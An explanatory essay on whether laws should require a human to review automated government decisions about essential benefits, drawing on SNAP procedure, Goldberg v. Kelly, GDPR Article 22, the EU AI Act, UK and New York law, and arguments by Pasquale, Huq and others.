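# Should a Human Have to Decide? Automated Government Decisions About Essential Benefits

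## How benefit claims are decided and where machines enter

Governments provide food aid, disability income, health cover and home care to people who could not otherwise afford them. Officials used to decide by hand who qualified. Many agencies now use software for part of that work, and sometimes the software itself determines the outcome, which is called an automated decision. Whether the law should require a person to take part depends a good deal on what these decisions involve, how they go wrong and how much a mistake harms the claimant.

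### From application to appeal

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans still call food stamps, is a typical example of how benefit claims are decided. The federal government pays for the food and sets the main rules, and state agencies decide the claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), an average of 42.4 million people received SNAP each month in fiscal year 2025, and the average household got about $353 a month.

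A household first applies to its state agency. An eligibility worker must then interview a member of the household, under the rules set out in *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme. So a person already takes part in every first claim, at least at the interview. But Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies often hold interviews only during working hours, and that people commonly cite the interview as the largest barrier to getting SNAP.

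The household also sends proof of what it has told the agency, such as pay stubs and rent bills. According to USDA, the agency usually has 30 days to send notice of its decision, though the poorest applicants can get help within seven. A household with less than $100 in cash or savings and less than $150 in monthly income qualifies for the faster service. If the agency approves the application, it loads benefits onto a payment card each month, counting from the date of the application. After a set period, the household has to show again that it qualifies.

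An agency must normally give at least 10 days' warning to cut or end the benefit before then, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of adverse action*. The notice must explain the reason in plain language and mention the right to a hearing. A household that disagrees has 90 days to request a hearing. The hearing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) require an impartial official who had no direct part in the original decision, and give the state 60 days to hold the hearing and announce the result. A household that asks before the warning period ends generally keeps its old benefit while it waits, but owes the difference if it loses.

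A new applicant has no existing benefit to keep during an appeal. An applicant who is wrongly denied can recover the missing money at a hearing, according to USDA's *Facts About SNAP*, but has to get by without it until then.

Disability claims go through much the same stages, but the evidence is mostly medical records rather than pay stubs, and the decision depends less on arithmetic and more on a judgement about what the person can still do.

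Software can act at nearly every step. It can answer an applicant's questions, check identity, turn a scanned pay stub into text, work out eligibility, flag cases for review, write the notice and sort the appeals. Even the early steps can decide a claim in practice. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, a 2021 review of European systems, cites a British audit of the online identity check for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Only 38% of claimants managed to verify their identity online, and many of the rest had to take their documents to a local office before anyone considered whether they qualified.

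The US health department's plan for state and local agencies sorts these uses by risk (HHS, 2024). The department put tools that make and enact eligibility decisions in the same top tier as tools that only recommend a decision to a caseworker, reasoning that both shape the outcome. If that is right, an official's name on a decision is weak evidence of who or what made it.

### Written rules, scores and language models

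The oldest kind of benefits software is a written rule turned into code. SNAP's payment formula suits this well. USDA's worked example, with figures for the year to September 2026, is a family of four with $1,500 a month in wages and $550 in social security. The formula subtracts 20% of the wages ($300), a standard $223 and the family's $362 in care costs for dependants, which leaves $1,165. Housing costs of $700 exceed half of that by $117.50, and subtracting this excess leaves a net income of $1,047.50. SNAP assumes the family can spend 30% of this on food, or $315 after rounding up, and pays the rest of the $994 maximum for four people, which is $679.

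A computer will do that sum more reliably than a tired caseworker. The inputs require judgement, such as deciding who in the house buys and cooks food together, or whether a parent needs the childcare in order to work. A coded rule can also be wrong, and the error then affects everyone the rule applies to. The Universal Credit software counted the wages that arrived within a calendar month and ignored how often a person got paid, so a worker with two paydays in one month seemed to earn more than usual and received a smaller benefit. Human Rights Watch reports that the British government chose this method because it was easier to automate. In France, the family benefits agency admitted that a 2021 software update had caused delays and errors for 1 to 2% of about six million people on a housing allowance, or at least 60,000 people. One woman learned that she supposedly owed €1,400. A caseworker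 saw that the debt was a software error but could not correct it in the system.

Statistical scores, by contrast, come from a model that a developer trains on past cases. The model estimates how likely it is that a new payment contains an error, a claimant is committing fraud, or a job seeker will find work. Nevada has bought monthly scores from the software company SAS that rank SNAP decisions by the chance of a mistake and the money involved, so that staff know which files to open first. SAS (2026) reports that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results, though that figure comes from the firm selling the product.

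Nevada uses its scores to direct staff attention. Austria's employment service went further and used predicted job prospects to decide how much help people got, giving less to those whose prospects looked either poor or very good. Scores are also usually harder for claimants to check than coded rules. A claimant can check the SNAP formula against a pay stub, but a fraud score is based on patterns in other people's cases, so a pay stub can't disprove it. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled against the fraud-scoring system SyRI largely because people could not see how it reached their scores and so could not challenge them.

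Language models, the newest of these tools, are trained on very large amounts of text and can summarise a case file, draft a letter or hold a conversation. They can handle messy documents that coded rules cannot. They also make mistakes in fluent, confident prose. New York City's chatbot, for example, wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, according to Ho and colleagues. In 2024 HHS listed case-file summaries among its low-risk uses, describing them as a starting point for someone who would then go into the details. That seems optimistic for an office with a backlog, where a caseworker who has time to read only the summary will base the decision on it.

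An agency can chain all of these together. A language model might pull the wages from a pay stub, a coded rule might calculate the benefit, and a score might determine whether anybody looks at the result. If the model misreads the stub, even a correctly coded rule will calculate the wrong amount.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

A wrongful refusal means denying, cutting or ending a benefit to which the person was entitled, and a wrongful grant means paying a benefit to which the person was not entitled. An underpayment is a partial wrongful refusal, and an overpayment is a partial wrongful grant. The claimant bears the cost of a wrongful refusal straight away, while taxpayers bear the cost of a wrongful grant, at least until the agency discovers the error and asks for the money back.

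The American food aid program, SNAP, measures payment errors and improper denials separately. The payment error rate, 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, combines overpayments and underpayments, and most of these errors are unintentional, as the Newsweek reporter Blake notes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Ho and colleagues report that states handled 34% of SNAP denials improperly in 2019 and 45% in 2023. Not all of these were wrongful refusals, because the count includes correct denials with a faulty procedure or inadequate notice. Even so, the figures make it hard to treat the human-run system as a safe baseline. The federal government does not fine states for a persistently high rate of improper denials.

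### What makes a decision high-stakes

A life-sustaining benefit is public support whose loss threatens a person's food, shelter, health or basic care. A decision about one is high-stakes if a mistake would do severe harm, the harm would come quickly, a later correction could not undo it, and the person has little else to live on in the meantime. These conditions are matters of degree, and a decision can meet some more fully than others.

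A stopped food payment usually scores high on all of them. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, 37.1% of SNAP households received the maximum amount, which the formula gives to those with no net income. If the payment stops, such a household will eat less within weeks, and a hearing can restore the money only after the household has gone without food. But about 9% of households received only the minimum benefit, now $25 a month, and for some of them a mistaken cut would be more of a nuisance than an emergency.

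A reduced home-care package is a less obvious case than an outright termination because the person loses only some hours, but a definition limited to terminations would miss the harm a reduction can do. If the lost hours were the ones in which somebody helped a disabled man out of bed, the harm starts the next morning. Restoring the hours months later does not undo a fall or an untreated sore in the meantime. Arkansas let an algorithm set home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that thousands of residents lost hours, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

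A late tax refund may involve more money than either. Most people who are owed one have wages coming in, and the refund repairs nearly all of the damage when it arrives. But for a family that was counting on the money to stop an eviction, the delay is an emergency. A decision about a refund can therefore occasionally be high-stakes even though a refund is not a life-sustaining benefit, and a decision about food aid can occasionally be minor. Lawmakers will still mostly have to draw the line by type of benefit, because an agency cannot inspect each person's savings and family ties before choosing a procedure. Some hard cases will be misclassified as a result.

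### Goldberg v. Kelly

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar constitutional line in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City welfare recipients had sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without hearing them first. By the time the case reached the Court, the city had adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who had doubts about a recipient discussed them with the recipient and could then recommend a cut. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter explaining why and had seven days to request a review by a higher official, with a written statement in support. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full hearing in person only afterwards.

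The Court held that this was not enough. Welfare is a legal entitlement for those who qualify, so the government may not take it away without due process, meaning a fair procedure. Before a cut takes effect, recipients must have timely notice of the reasons and a chance to argue their case aloud, question any witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they can find one. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have helped make the decision under review and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. The hearing need not resemble a trial. Welfare differed from, for example, a refused tax exemption because a wrongful cut could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

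The Court required a hearing only for recipients who want one. On that reasoning, software could propose a cut that takes effect if nobody objects. The ruling is therefore not an early human-in-the-loop requirement, meaning a rule that no decision may take effect until a person has considered it and could have changed it. New York's procedure already involved as many as three officials, but the Court found it inadequate because the recipient could not speak to the one who made the final decision. The holding also covers only people who already receive welfare, not new applicants.

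Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, worried about those applicants because safeguards for current recipients can make applicants wait longer. He predicted that if agencies could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate exhaustively before starting them, leaving needy people destitute in the meantime. SNAP's 30-day limit now restricts such delays, at least on paper.

### The extent of use in 2026

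Ho and colleagues describe American states adopting AI for benefits in waves, first for fraud detection, then for chatbots, and then to help decide claims. All three uses were in place or on order in 2026. Axios found that some states were introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid, New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on unemployment applications, and Florida lawmakers were budgeting for an AI check of SNAP eligibility. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes a California health plan whose conversational AI had made more than 800,000 calls to remind members to renew their coverage, while county officials still decided the renewals.

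Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia use AI to analyse food-aid cases, Blake reports. A state official testified in March that Michigan's tool had analysed 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has since requested records to find out how the tool affects decisions and whether it works. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) puts the states' spending on such systems in the millions of dollars and calls the technology untested. Use of these systems is likely to grow because a 2025 federal law makes states with high payment error rates liable for part of the cost of food aid, and stricter work rules and more frequent eligibility checks will increase agencies' workload from 2027.

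Supporters of requiring a human decision argue that a machine cannot properly weigh one person's circumstances or be held accountable for the result, so nobody should lose food or care on its output alone. Opponents reply that claimants also go without food or care while waiting for an overworked official, so the requirement can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

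## What a human-in-the-loop requirement demands

People who argue about human-in-the-loop requirements often have different rules in mind. One person might want an official to read every file before a payment stops, while another would be satisfied if the claimant could reach a human afterwards. Strictly speaking, only the first is a human-in-the-loop requirement, because the second lets the decision take effect before a human is involved. A lawmaker who wants the strict version must still settle which decisions it covers, when the official must act, and what the official needs in order to review a decision rather than just sign it.

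### Trigger, timing and powers

The trigger determines which decisions have to wait for a person. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision when its impact is likely to be "high" or "very high", according to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). European data protection law uses a different trigger, which is whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Both refusing and granting a benefit have such an effect, so a trigger of this kind can delay approvals as well as refusals. Britain's new rules for the police, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, cover only decisions with an adverse effect. If a benefits law used that wording, software could approve claims by itself, and only refusals and cuts would wait for an official.

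A human reviewer can act before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or after somebody complains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight while the system is running matters most, because a person can still prevent harm from the output. This argument is especially strong for life-sustaining benefits.

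The person also needs the authority to override the software, the evidence in the file, enough time to read it and enough training to understand it. Poland's job centres show that a formal power to override can be useless in practice. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could change the result. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, the EDPS reports, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

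The EDPS adds a condition, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues, that the reviewer must be trying to reach a fair result. A statute can't make an official care about fairness, but an agency can at least avoid rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close.

### In, on and over the loop

A person is in the loop if each decision has to wait for them. For food aid, a caseworker would review every proposed cut and decide whether it should go ahead. A person is on the loop if the software makes the cuts by itself while the person watches and can halt or reverse them. A person is over the loop if they control the system as a whole without handling individual claims. They might choose the software, set the score at which it flags a claim, audit the results and switch it off if they look wrong.

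These positions are suited to catching different kinds of mistakes. Someone watching the totals might notice that terminations had doubled overnight, but wouldn't notice one misread pay stub. A caseworker with the file open might catch the pay stub without knowing that the same error was happening in every office in the state. Staff time matters too, since one supervisor can watch thousands of automated decisions in the time a caseworker needs to read a few files.

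Writers do not use the terms consistently. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) reports that some commentators say "in the loop" when a system runs automatically and people override only its obvious errors, which is closer to being on the loop. Others stretch the phrase to include the programmers. *Strange Loops* itself counts a person as in the loop if a machine does the initial sorting and the person has some meaningful influence over particular cases. Moving a case up the queue can be enough. That definition is too loose for a rule meant to prevent wrongful refusals, because a clerk who can only reorder the queue cannot stop benefits from being cut.

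### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were policy guidance, and 10 concerned controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

The most common approach, taken by 20 of the 41 policies, is to restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. All 20 are laws or bills. Some forbid such decisions by default, as in Kenya and South Africa, while others, as in Brazil, allow them but give the person affected certain protections. Twelve explicitly let that person ask a human to review the decision. Many of these policies therefore allow software to decide first and involve a human only if someone asks.

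Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, meaning that an official may use the algorithm's output but must be free to depart from it. Canada's directive is one of these, but ten are the American risk-score documents, many of which come from the companies and agencies behind the tools. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, answered worries about its child-welfare score by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. Such a promise is easy to make, and outsiders can learn little from it about how often officials use their discretion.

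The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds some agreement on what it involves. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

These numbers cover only the documents Green found by searching news stories, academic articles and vendors' material, and they include proposals as well as laws in force. The survey still shows how much the typical rule depends on the word "solely". Green points out that many contested government algorithms already leave the final decision to a human, at least nominally, so a restriction on "solely" automated decisions never applies to them. An agency whose system is fully automated can try to escape the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Green also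 argues that even diligent reviewers mostly fail to catch errors, a claim that depends more on evidence than on how the rule is worded.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 can apply to a simple coded formula, a statistical score or a language model, because the test is whether the processing is automated, not whether it involves AI.

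Although Article 22 is worded as a right, European authorities treat it as a ban that applies whether or not anybody objects. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for breaching it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the drivers lost their income from the app while suspended. Uber has appealed. A driver whose earnings stop without warning is in much the same position as a benefits claimant whose payments stop.

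The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must have suitable safeguards in all three cases, but Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that only the contract and consent exceptions explicitly require a chance to contest the decision with a human. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law that authorises its decisions. Article 22 leaves the safeguards in such a law to lawmakers, although the regulation's preamble suggests that they should include human intervention. A parliament can therefore allow software to decide benefit claims. Decisions based on health data face a stricter test, which matters for disability claims.

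In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which software produced a score and somebody else acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only a general account of its method and argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had.

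The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The same reasoning could apply to a fraud or eligibility score that caseworkers nearly always follow. If it does, the agency could not avoid Article 22 just by having a caseworker give final approval, because the decision would have been made when the software produced the score. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends, because the judgment concerned a private contract and the Court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

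The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, require "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an official routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, describes how an Austrian court has since assessed whether human involvement is real. The court gave weight to training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, record-keeping and discussing the outcome with the person concerned. An outsider can check all of these, unlike an official's assurance that they thought about the case.

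### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through the design of the software. Point 5(a) of its Annex III lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus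 on AI*, 2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that someone be able to reverse an output, but not that anyone review each output before it takes effect, so it does not require a human in the loop. The Act does require review before action for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match. It has no similar rule for benefits. An agency might therefore satisfy the AI Act with a supervisor on the loop, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

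The AI Act also leaves out some software that decides benefit claims. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a coded payment formula like the one for US food aid.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for benefits and other uses listed in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, states that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Systems on the market before the new date can remain exempt as long as their design stays the same, although the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for public authorities' older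 systems. An agency that buys its software early could therefore have several years without any Article 14 duties.

### Britain's new rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

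The old ban now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. An agency may still automate these decisions if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. Somewhat oddly, this gives a disabled person whose claim depends on medical records more protection from automation than a parent whose rent support depends on wages, even if losing the money would be just as disastrous for the parent.

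While Parliament was considering the bill, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in written evidence that the change would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data was at stake. For benefits, the loss may be smaller than this suggests, because the old rule already allowed automation authorised by law, and the Social Security Act 1998 lets the government use computers to make benefit decisions. The barristers' magazine Counsel notes that the 1998 Act also presumes that a human is responsible for the computer, so a fully automated system with little oversight might still be unlawful.

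The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out its test for meaningful human involvement in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should look at the decision while there is still time to affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, and take account of the data behind it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. Every decision needs this review, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

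This test is the most detailed in any of these rules, and it arrived just as British law stopped requiring human involvement for most decisions. It now mainly determines who gets the safeguards. Under these rules, a claimant can ask for human intervention after a decision only if no official properly reviewed the claim beforehand, though ordinary benefit appeals remain. Shoosmiths points out that the old ban gave organisations a reason to include a person in the process, and that this reason has largely gone where no sensitive data is involved.

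The test could also change. The Act lets a government minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use that power to require proper reviews of benefit cuts, or to accept a quick glance at a screen.

### New York's law

New York State's LOADinG Act, short for Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government, became law in December 2024. The original text barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance benefits unless the systems were under continuing and meaningful human review. The same condition applied to other uses that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it and have the authority to approve, deny or change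 its decisions.

That covers most of what a reviewer needs, but the wording was vague about timing. It required review and control of the decision-making process, and an agency could have argued that supervising the process as a whole was enough. Amendments in 2025 narrowed the act and shifted its emphasis towards disclosure, so the original text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what New York agencies must do now.

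### Real and apparent involvement

All of these rules address whether a person really takes part. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that it also matters whether a person seems to take part, since either can happen without the other. They describe four combinations, which the table applies to benefits.

| | A person can influence the outcome | No person can influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
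| **A person seems to be involved** | *Manifest humanity:* a caseworker interviews the claimant, reads the file and decides | *Skeuomorphic humanity:* a refusal letter carries an official's name, but software made the decision and nobody checked it |
| **No person seems to be involved** | *Faux automation:* a website displays an instant-looking result that a clerk actually chose | *Full automation:* a website calculates the benefit and makes clear that no official took part |

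A skeuomorph is an object that imitates an older design, such as an electric candle with fake wax drips. Skeuomorphic humanity is probably the worst of these combinations for a claimant. A claimant who believes an official has weighed her circumstances may conclude that she has nothing left to explain, when nobody has heard her explanation. Faux automation probably does less damage, but it hides the one person who could tell her why she was refused.

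A false appearance of human involvement also distorts public debate, because voters cannot easily decide whether they want software to cut off food aid if every letter suggests that an official did it. An organisation may even mistake its own automated decisions for human ones. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment software as merely supporting human decisions, although in practice people often had no meaningful involvement. A benefits agency in Britain that made the same mistake would wrongly conclude that it owed claimants none of the new safeguards.

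Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, agencies will have to inform people when a listed system makes or assists in a decision about them. Telling people makes the process look better, but it does not mean a human has reviewed the decision.

### Who counts as the human?

Suppose an official receives a list of 500 proposed benefit terminations and approves them all without opening a file. Because the official could have rejected any of them, the decisions are not solely automated on a literal reading. The EU guidelines and the ICO would both treat this as a rubber stamp. Britain's separate rule for its intelligence services is weaker, because it does not cover a decision if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The official had that opportunity in every case, so a benefits law that copied this wording would permit the unexamined approvals it was meant to prevent.

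If the official properly reads only 50 of the 500 files, it makes sense to say that only those 50 decisions had a human in the loop. The ICO takes the same view of spot checks. It may be hard to tell which files the official read, since an approval looks the same either way. Records of how long each file was open and which documents the official looked at would help an auditor tell.

The ICO says that a decision remains solely automated if a human only enters the data and the system does the rest. But some inputs, such as who in a home shares meals, require judgement, and the worker who supplies them may effectively decide how much food aid a household gets. Even so, that worker would not satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement without a chance to see the result and correct it. In Australia's aged-care system, for example, assessors answer the questions but cannot change the software's result.

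The person who wrote the rules does not count as the human in the loop either. The ICO reasons that design happens long before anyone applies the system to a particular claimant, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude designers for a similar reason. A rule-writer can decide that childcare costs should count, but does not know about the mother whose receipts the scanner misread.

The ICO also says, however, that software may not be making a decision if it simply applies a rule that a human has already set. Its example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets a machine reject the rest. If the same reasoning covered a benefit formula, an agency could argue that no human needed to be in the loop because the legislature had already made the decision. That argument would be weak for most benefit claims, because the ICO itself lists approving or refusing a benefit as an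 example of a legal effect, and even a fixed formula depends on facts about the claimant that somebody has to establish. Still, a lawmaker who wants to cover coded rules would be wise to say so explicitly.

An official who hears an appeal has real power over an individual case and usually has the whole file. Whether that official is in the loop depends on whether benefits continue during the appeal. If a SNAP household appeals in time to keep its benefit, a person considers the cut before it takes effect. A household that misses the deadline, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, gets no review before the cut, and a new applicant gets none before a denial takes effect.

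## The argument that a machine should not make these decisions

People who oppose automated benefit decisions often point to software that made mistakes. Some of them would object even if the software were nearly always right, because they think that a person who may lose food, shelter or care should have another person decide. Their argument from principle has four premises:

1. A decision about a life-sustaining benefit is grave.
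2. The state owes anyone who faces a grave decision individual consideration, reasons and someone who answers for the result.
3. A machine cannot provide these things.
4. A human decision-maker can.

If all of this is true, the state should not let a machine make such decisions alone. This argument is stronger than a complaint about error rates because better software would not refute it. But it depends on what a human official can offer, and a claimant benefits only if the official actually provides it.

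### What the state owes a claimant

Few people deny that ending a person's food aid or disability income is grave, but it is harder to show that the state therefore owes that person a human decision. The American law professor Frank Pasquale, in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, a fair procedure must include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human decision-maker, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He draws on *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that even pupils facing a suspension of ten days or less must learn what they are accused of and have a chance to tell their side. Ending a disability benefit is more serious than a short suspension, so it surely requires at least those protections.

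As far as Pasquale knows, no top court has decided whether a human must do the listening and explaining. He infers that a human must, because all the earlier cases involved people dealing with people. That inference is shaky, since judges who never had to consider a machine cannot have ruled one out.

Pasquale also imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program search their social media for signs that they are fit for work. If the program decides that they are, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal. He thinks this would offend their dignity even if they could apply again later. Most people would probably agree, but the offer combines a machine's decision with surveillance, a crude test of disability and the loss of any appeal. If the program read only the medical records the claimant had sent in, explained its conclusion and allowed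 an appeal to a judge, much of the objection would disappear. Whatever was left would need a separate defence.

One such defence appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. Consider a man who has missed three appointments at a job centre. A statistical score treats him like everyone else who missed three, whereas an official can learn that his wife was dying. The contrast is less sharp with a language model, which could read a letter from him explaining this. Officials also generalise, and one who has heard many excuses over twenty years may not believe him.

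Another argument for human decision-makers is that they can draw on feelings and values. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that software shifts decisions towards whatever is easy to count, and that machines lack the emotions that help people notice what matters in somebody else's life. Many decisions also involve a choice between values, so there is no correct answer to calculate. The paper gives the example of criminal sentencing, where a model may predict whether a man will reoffend, but the prediction does not determine how much that risk should affect his sentence. Similarly, software might estimate how many hours of home care an elderly woman needs to stay safe, but somebody still has to decide how much her wish to go to church each week should count against the budget.

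Language models can work from letters and transcripts, which weakens the objection that machines consider only what can be counted. They have done less to weaken the objection about values. A model may well suggest a sensible balance between the woman's wishes and the budget, but that doesn't mean it should have the authority to impose that balance on her.

Solove and Matsumi also think that people often review a machine's output badly, and that nobody yet has a workable plan for combining human and machine decision-making. Their argument therefore supports having an official decide the case from the beginning much more than it supports having an official check what software has proposed, which is all that most human-in-the-loop rules require.

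In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A juror could one day be a defendant, and knowing this encourages the juror to take the decision seriously. The defendant faces a process that citizens have imposed on themselves. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that this relationship between judge and judged makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They would therefore keep some human judgment even if machines became better by every practical measure.

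*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the aim is to make the state take hunger seriously, a legislature could set a very strict limit on wrongful refusals by software.

The idea also fits juries better than benefit offices. Jurors are ordinary citizens who serve briefly, while a caseworker has a permanent job and a salary. The caseworker could still lose that job and need food aid, so the roles are reversible to some extent. But caseworkers usually cannot show mercy by giving food aid to a family that fails the income test.

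A machine's clearest shortcoming is that it cannot be held accountable for its decisions. It cannot lose its job or feel ashamed, and Pasquale cites a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Still, someone other than the decision-maker can answer for a decision. A minister already answers for thousands of decisions by staff the minister has never met, and could answer for software in the same way. But even with the minister accountable, there might be nobody who could explain to the claimant what happened in her case.

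### Huq's four grounds

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq looks for a general justification for such a right and concludes that there isn't one. Because people design every automated system and choose its data, he reasons that the right must mean human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. He considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way the state ought to act, and the wider effects on society.

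Greater accuracy would be a good reason to prefer human decisions. Huq argues, however, that under American law people have no right to a correct decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably low across many cases. He also thinks the evidence mostly favours machines on tasks that both can do. In one study he cites, replacing judges' decisions with a model's could have cut the rate of repeat offending among people released after domestic violence charges from 20% to 10%. But that evidence is about predicting crime, while a benefit decision usually depends on whether somebody meets the legal conditions now. A model that predicts crime well may still be bad at assessing disability.

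The person affected might want to take part in the decision whether or not it changes the outcome. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision-maker. A rushed official may judge a claimant in minutes or dislike her, and with a machine she can avoid the embarrassment of having a powerful stranger judge her failings. He suspects that the wish for a human is partly a matter of taste, and that today's children may not share it. He also points out that nobody has a right to mercy, though some claimants may be hoping for it.

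A claimant may also know something that the machine does not. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. He gives several reasons for not building a general right on her case:

- Human reviewers introduce errors of their own, and in several studies of criminal justice their changes made the results less accurate overall.
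- The people who ask for a review will often be those with money or education, and some will win benefits they should not get.
- If the law fixes in advance which facts count, nothing else that a claimant says can matter.
- Correcting cases one at a time can leave the faulty data in place and delay a proper repair.

The point about fixed facts does not fit Taylor's own case. She was asking someone to correct a fact that the system had wrong, not to consider an unusual reason. Huq is right that somebody should also repair the data, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

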